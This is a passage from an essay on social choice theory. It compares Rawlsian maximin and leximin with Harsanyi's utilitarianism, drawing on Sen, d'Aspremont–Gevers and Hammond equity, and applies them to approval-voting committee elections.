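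Harsanyi also uses a version of the veil of ignorance, but concludes that someone with an equal chance of being each member of society should choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. In the running election with four seats, a voter who did not know which of the 100 ballots was hers could expect 2.64 approved members from AAAA and 1.66 from AABC. Choosing AABC because of the worst case means acting as if she were certain to be the C voter, when the chance is 1 in 100. Harsanyi compares this to turning down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash.

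Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that maximin as a principle of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise treats the disagreement as one about moral ideals and not about a mistake in decision theory. On this reading, Rawls models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. Gambling on being an A voter is then irrelevant, because the C voter has to live with the result and can ask why her interests gave way.

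Rawls answered the medical and educational examples by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this "a singularly inept defense". He argues that governments face the same choice between patients who would benefit most and patients who are most seriously ill, and he sees no reason why moral principles should change with the number of people. A further reply to the examples about disability is that Rawls, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, leaves the care of severely disabled citizens to principles of health care that follow from fair equality of opportunity, not to the difference principle.

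Neither of Rawls's replies helps justify maximin or leximin committee rules. An election for a faculty council is a small-scale decision, so his first reply would exclude it from the difference principle. His second suggests that an organisation could protect its most vulnerable members by means other than the election rule, for instance by giving them rights that no committee can override.

### What a score can measure

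Sen gives a better reply to Harsanyi, arguing that the objection has force only if it makes sense to say that one person gains more than another loses. If people can agree on who is worse off but not by how much, priority for the worse-off is much more persuasive. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if only gains are comparable between people, anonymity, strong Pareto and their independence condition lead to the utilitarian rule. If only levels are comparable, the same conditions lead to leximin, provided that the rule is also separable and does not always favour the best-off.

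Approval ballots fall between these cases. They show that a voter has two approved members, but not how much the second one matters to her. Suppose a voter's first approved member is worth 10 points and each further one is worth 1. In the running election with four seats, AAAA then totals 858 points and AAAB 1,122, so the utilitarian winner changes from AAAA to AAAB. Leximin elects AABC under any rescaling that is the same for all voters and always gives more points for more approved members. This robustness is an advantage, but it comes from ignoring information that voters may have. As d'Aspremont and Gevers remark about their own result, once comparisons between people are possible, there is little reason to allow only one kind.

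### From two people to many

Priority for the worse-off of two people may seem reasonable when their gains are hard to compare. Priority for one person over a billion is a different matter, and Sen considers this the least acceptable feature of leximin. The first can nevertheless lead to the second. Suppose that four people have scores of 0, 9, 9 and 9. By Hammond equity, each of the following lists is at least as good as the one before:

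- 0.1, 5, 9, 9
- 0.2, 5, 5, 9
- 0.3, 5, 5, 5

Each step affects only two people, but by the end, one person has gained 0.3 and the other three have lost 4 each. With a billion people and smaller steps, that person's total gain could be just as small. Sen proves a general version of this from two-person equity, separability and two technical conditions. Hammond's *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) shows more broadly that, under similar conditions, if any of several notions of equity applies to conflicts between two people, it must apply to the whole society.

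Sen concludes that leximin is too extreme for large groups, but he still criticizes utilitarianism because it can violate equity even between two people. He does not reject the two-person principle, but he questions separability, the condition that extends it to larger groups.

The chain needs fractional scores, however, so it need not apply to committees. If scores are whole numbers, the worst-off voter's score rises by at least 1 at every step and soon catches up with the others. For committees of up to five seats, the points in proportional approval voting satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and Hammond equity. The closest case compares scores of 2 and 3, worth 3.33 points in total, with scores of 1 and 5, worth 3.28. Yet the rule gives the lone C voter nothing in the running election with four seats. An organiser of a small committee can therefore accept priority for the worse-off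 of two voters without accepting that one voter outweighs any number of others.

### Which committees suit each ideal

Sen distinguishes between combining people's interests and combining their judgements about what would be good for society. Leximin is a possible way to do the first but not, he argues, the second. d'Aspremont and Gevers likewise say that their analysis concerns judgements about social welfare, not committee decisions. The distinction matters for elections because voters can use approvals to express either interests or judgements. Residents who approve a site for a clinic near their homes are expressing an interest, and a low score means they have far to travel. Members of a prize jury who approve a novel are expressing a judgement, and a juror whose favourites all lose has not been treated unfairly. Neither maximin nor leximin suits the jury, because its members want the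 best books, not the most evenly distributed satisfaction.

Leximin suits choices that benefit each participant, such as facilities, shared software or activities for a group weekend, especially if the group is small and its members' needs are about equally important. With larger groups, it suits organisers only if they would accept a clear loss for nearly everyone to help one person. Otherwise, they need a rule that gives more weight to the number of people affected.

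Maximin works best as a first step for bodies in which every member must have a spokesperson, such as a board with a few well-defined constituencies and enough seats for all of them. The organisers can then fill the remaining seats by total approvals or in proportion to the number of voters. Advisory panels that collect different views are closer to the ideal of reflecting each opinion, and the protective criterion serves that purpose with fewer faults than maximin. In a parliament, seats also carry voting power, so fairness depends partly on the number of supporters. Giving a party with one supporter as many seats as a party with 66 would be hard to justify to the larger party's supporters.
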